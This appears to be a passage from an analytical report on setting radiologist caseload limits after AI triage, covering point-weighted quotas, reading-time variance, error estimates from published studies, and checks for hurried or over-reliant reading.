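A quota of 36 scans is right only if a third of them are simple. On a day with 6 simple and 30 complex scans, the radiologist would need 486 minutes. Counting all scans equally also rewards anyone who picks the simple ones and leaves the complex ones for a colleague.

The department can avoid both problems by giving a simple scan 1 point and a complex one 2.5, in proportion to their reading times. The daily limit is then 72 points, or 432 minutes at 6 minutes per point. The day with 30 complex scans would come to 81 points, so another reader would have to take some of the scans.

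A real department would need more than two types of case. The two Swiss radiologists in the study by Sexauer and Bestler timed themselves and averaged about 10 minutes for a wrist CT, 16 for an abdominal CT, and 32 for a scan of a patient with multiple injuries. The less experienced radiologist averaged 20 minutes per scan and the other 15, though they may have read different mixes of scans. A new radiologist may need a lower caseload limit than an experienced one.

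The points should depend only on facts known before anyone reads the scan, such as the body parts covered and whether there are older scans to compare. If they depend on the report, a complex scan is recorded as simple when the radiologist misses a tumour. American cytology has used this kind of rule. According to CAP Today, laboratories could count some slides as half a slide if the cells covered no more than half the area, which anyone can check before the search begins.

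Measured times are an easier place to start than the stopping-time formula from industrial inspection, which could serve as a cross-check for a few important findings.

### Allowing for slow days

A quota equal to the average leaves the radiologist short of time on about half of all days. In the Swiss study, abdominal CTs had a standard deviation of about 5 minutes, and head CTs nearly 6. Suppose that the invented department's complex scans have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and its simple ones 2. The variance per scan has one part from differences within each type and another from the random mix of types:

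(⅓ × 2² + ⅔ × 5²) + ⅓ × ⅔ × (15 − 6)² = 18 + 18 = 36

The standard deviation is therefore 6 minutes per scan. If reading times are independent, the standard deviation of the total time for 36 scans is 6 × √36 = 36 minutes.

| Scans assigned | Average reading time | Days on which they fit into 432 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 432 minutes | 50% |
| 34 | 408 minutes | 75% |
| 32 | 384 minutes | 92% |

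The real percentages would be lower for 32 and 34 scans, because interruptions also vary from day to day.

Assigning a fixed number of each scan type removes the second half of the variance. A list of exactly 11 simple and 22 complex scans would fit on about 93% of days, so the department could assign 33 scans instead of 32. It could then cap each reader's list at 36 and hire enough people to keep the average at 33, which takes 9% more shifts than planning for an average of 36.

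Planning for the full 36 would also create a backlog. Suppose 36 scans arrive for each radiologist every day and everyone goes home on time. Radiologists would leave some scans unread on slow days, and on fast days they could read only the scans already waiting. After 100 shifts, the expected backlog would be more than 20 scans per radiologist, even though average capacity exactly matches demand.

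### Leaving the pace to the reader

Within the daily limit, the department should let radiologists decide how long to spend on each scan and when to take breaks. The English screening readers had both freedoms, and their sensitivity did not change significantly over 200 mammograms. A fixed 12 minutes per scan would give simple scans twice the time they need and complex ones too little.

Evidence on whether a fixed pace causes harm is mixed. In *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance*, twelve people sorted a simulated product into four quality grades under six combinations of speed and strictness, and their accuracy held up despite large differences in the time allowed. The study was small and the task quite unlike reading CT scans, but the result is a reason not to assume that every time limit causes errors.

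Compulsory breaks also have little direct support. In *Take a break*, radiologists who had a break during a two-hour session of breast tomosynthesis felt less tired than those who did not, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. The radiologists were experienced, and the session may have been too short to show an effect. The 45 minutes should still stay in the budget, because a radiologist who has to make up the time later will be tempted to skip the break.

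### Timing scans after triage has started

The calculation so far assumes that the remaining scans take as long as they did before triage, which may be wrong. The most clearly normal scans are probably the easiest for software to remove, and they are also the quickest to read. If the 20 simple scans that remain take 8 minutes each instead of 6, the average rises to 12.7 minutes and the quota falls to 34.

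AI can also change how long people spend on each type of case. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays without AI. At least four weeks later, they read the same X-rays with a list sorted by AI and software that drafted the reports. The median time for a normal X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. For X-rays with critical findings, it fell only from 3 minutes to 1.9 minutes.

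A critical film therefore went from taking one and a half times as long as a normal one to nearly ten times as long. A points system that used the old ratio would give critical films far too little credit. The size of the saving is less certain. The radiologists always used the AI on their second look at a film, different systems recorded the two sets of times, and the study did not test accuracy.

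*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) used reading times from before the software arrived because nobody knew how triage affected reading times. That is reasonable for a simulation of waiting times, but a quota needs times measured after the software arrives. The study also left out days on which a resident read fewer than 30 cases. If the invented department did the same, it would discard days on which difficult scans kept the count low, and its estimate of reading time would be too short.

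Times recorded under a tight quota are misleading too. If the department keeps 45 scans per shift and its radiologists finish on time, the log will show an average of 9.6 minutes per scan, the same as before triage. A manager could easily conclude that nothing had changed. The department should instead time scans over several weeks without a quota, and repeat this after each major software update.

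### Estimating the harm of a tight quota

The best available figures on errors come from Ivanovic and colleagues, who recorded 1.59 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts of up to 26 examinations and 2.58 on busier shifts. If volume causes that difference, a department whose tight quota moves it from the first rate to the second would find about 10 more errors per 10,000 scans in its audit. If weekend work, the kind of scan or something else causes it, the quota would add none. A department that has to defend its choice should report the whole range, 0 to 10 extra errors per 10,000 scans.

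Both ends of the range include only the errors that an audit like theirs detects. If such an audit finds between one in 13 and one in 21 of all errors, as estimated earlier, and the undetected errors rise in proportion, the upper end becomes roughly 130 to 210 extra errors per 10,000 scans.

The invented department is also above 26 scans at either quota, so if risk jumped at that point, it would be no higher at 45 scans than at 36. But the department's scans are now harder, so reading time is a better basis for comparison than the number of scans. At the normal pace, 45 of the remaining scans take as long as 56 scans from before triage, and 60 take as long as 75.

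In the four-group analysis, shifts of 45 and 56 examinations fall in the same group, with 2.44 errors per 1,000, and a shift of 75 falls in the next group, with 3.03. On these figures, a quota of 45 adds no recorded errors and a quota of 60 adds about 6 per 10,000, assuming the hospital's scans were like the invented department's before triage. A quota of 60 could do much more harm than this, because it would halve the time for complex scans, and the hospital's figures do not show what happens when everyone has to read them that fast.

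The time saved is easier to calculate. Reading 10,000 scans takes 278 shifts at 36 scans per shift and 222 at 45, a saving of 56 shifts. If the upper estimate of 10 extra errors is right, the department saves between five and six shifts for each extra error its audit records. Ivanovic and colleagues say that each institution should ideally analyse its own data, and the invented department can replace this range with its own figures once it has enough.

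### Checking whether the quota is safe

Errors surface slowly, so the department also needs indicators that change sooner. It should start recording them before triage begins, because they are hard to interpret without a baseline. A change in any of them can have a harmless explanation, so the department should first investigate rather than reprimand anyone.

#### Detection through the day

If tired or hurried radiologists miss more findings towards the end of a shift, the share of scans with a confirmed finding should fall. To detect a fall as large as Obaro and colleagues found in CT scans of the colon, the department would need about 630 scans from the start of shifts and 630 from the end. Using the first 12 and last 12 scans of each shift, this would take 53 shifts.

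AI triage can produce the same pattern even when nobody is tired. If the software puts suspicious scans at the top of the list, more of the early scans will contain findings. The department can avoid this problem by shuffling the non-urgent scans and comparing only those, or by spreading test cases with known findings evenly through the day.

Radiologists could keep their detection rate up by reporting more trivial or doubtful findings late in the day. Counting only findings that later tests confirm makes this harder. If the rate of confirmed findings falls late in the day, the department should lower the daily limit and check whether the late rate improves. If it doesn't, the cause may be the length of the shift rather than the number of scans.

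#### Reading times that bunch at the limit

With the reading times above, the number of scans a radiologist finishes in 432 minutes at their own pace would have a standard deviation of about three. A radiologist with a limit of 36 should therefore fall short on about half of all shifts. The chance of finishing exactly 36 on 20 shifts in a row would be roughly one in a million, so such a record suggests that the radiologist is speeding up or working through breaks to reach the number.

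The reading times of individual scans can show how readers are making up the missing minutes. Complex scans that usually take between 10 and 20 minutes may start to cluster around 10, or readers may speed up only on the last few scans of the day. If neither happens, they are probably taking the time from their breaks or working unpaid after the shift.

A radiologist can hide a hurried reading by leaving the scan open afterwards. Scrolling records help reveal this, though people can scroll without looking. Bunched reading times show that the radiologist has more scans than fit into the day, so the sensible response is to assign fewer.

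Unusually heavy days are also worth checking. The Dutch study linked errors to heavier workloads but, Radiology Business reports, not to time of day. Chance could explain much of the link to workload, so an alert for a heavy day is a reason to check on the radiologist, not evidence of an error.

#### Fewer overrulings of the AI

Hurried radiologists may accept more of the software's output without checking it. How often radiologists normally disagree with the software depends on the software and the task. In the Singapore study, radiologists removed at least one AI finding from 46.7% of chest X-rays and added a missing one to 3.1%. In the German screening study PRAIM, radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw. A department therefore has to compare its disagreement rate with its own past rate, not with a published figure.

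Departments should count the findings that radiologists add separately from the software marks they remove. A radiologist can remove a false mark after looking only at that spot, but has to search the rest of the image to find something the software missed. If additions fall by half and the software has not changed, radiologists may have stopped doing their own search.

In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, hurried people relied more on the AI but did not give up correct answers more often. A steady rate of abandoned correct answers is therefore not proof of safety either, and the department also needs to know how serious the accepted AI mistakes are. Asking radiologists how confident they feel would not help much, because people who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

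Radiologists who know that the department counts how often they overrule the AI can reject a few harmless marks each day to raise the count. It is harder to game a test that mixes in old scans on which the software is known to have erred, if those scans look like ordinary cases. If radiologists accept those errors more often than they used to, the department should give them more time per scan, and could also hide the AI output until they have made a first decision.

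#### Blinded second readings

A second reading can show whether radiologists miss more findings on scans they read quickly. The department should choose scans that a radiologist read much faster than usual for that type and mix them with randomly chosen ones. It should also include some that were read slowly, because errors were associated with longer readings in the neuroradiology comparison described earlier. The second reader should not see the first report or know why a scan was chosen.

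Scans that the software removed need the same check, because nobody has read them and, as PRAIM showed, software can label a cancer normal. Even if second readers find no misses in a sample of 1,000 removed scans, the true miss rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

The time for these readings has to come out of the same 432 minutes. If the department rereads 5% of all scans, each radiologist's share is about two of the 36 remaining scans and one of the 24 removed ones. At the usual reading times, that takes about 29 minutes per shift and lowers the limit from 36 new scans to 33. Adding the audit without lowering the limit makes the problem worse, because it leaves less time for each scan.

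A department can make its results look better by choosing lenient colleagues to reread scans, so it should draw second readers by lot and test them with some scans that have known misses. If scans that were read quickly have more misses than randomly chosen ones, the radiologists who read them need fewer scans per shift. If the scans the software removed contain misses, the department should make the software more cautious or send that type of scan back to people.

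#### Unread scans

A workload limit that protects accuracy can harm patients whose scans are still waiting to be read. The department should measure its backlog in minutes of reading time, because 30 complex scans need 450 minutes and 30 simple ones only 180. If it counts scans instead, a manager can make the backlog look smaller by having everyone read the simple ones first. Recording the age of the oldest unread scan also helps show when scans are being put off.

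Triage can protect urgent patients while a backlog lasts. According to *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, moving suspicious scans forward saves the most time in busy, short-staffed clinics and does little in quiet ones. In the paper's model, the software flags 95% of diseased cases and wrongly flags 11% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 waiting scans showed disease, the software would move 95 of them to the front, along with 99 false alarms. The other five would wait behind all the flagged scans, so the department still needs a maximum waiting time for every scan.

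If the backlog grows while radiologists are working at the limit, the department needs more reading hours. Raising the limit would shrink the backlog, but the department still wouldn't know whether the faster readings were safe.

### Who may raise the limit

The person responsible for clearing the backlog should not be able to raise the limit alone. One model is New York's exception for experienced cervical screeners, which the state now proposes to remove. The New York State Department of Health requires the laboratory director to approve each higher limit in writing and notify the state.

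In the invented department, a manager could lower the limit at any time, but only the radiologist in charge of quality could raise it, and only with new reading times and results from the checks. Suppose that, after a software update, complex scans take 13 minutes instead of 15 when nobody has a quota. The average for the remaining scans would fall to 10.7 minutes, and the limit could rise from 36 to 40. If confirmed detection and the second readings show no decline, the department could try 40 with a randomly chosen half of its radiologists and keep the others at 36.

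New York requires laboratories to reassess each screener every six months, or every three months during the first year with semi-automated equipment. The shorter interval also suits AI triage, since the mix of scans may still be changing. Three months is too short to measure a rare kind of miss, so a first review that finds no problems is a reason to continue the trial without raising the limit again. The department should also let radiologists discuss any disagreement that counts against them, as New York's guidance suggests for screeners, because the second reader may be wrong.

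In an emergency such as a major road accident, the senior radiologist on duty should be able to lift the limit for that shift, but only for urgent scans. A rested colleague should then reread the extra scans as soon as possible. The department should record each exception and its reason, since a manager could otherwise call every busy evening an emergency. If exceptions happen most weeks, they are part of the normal workload, and the department has to staff for them.
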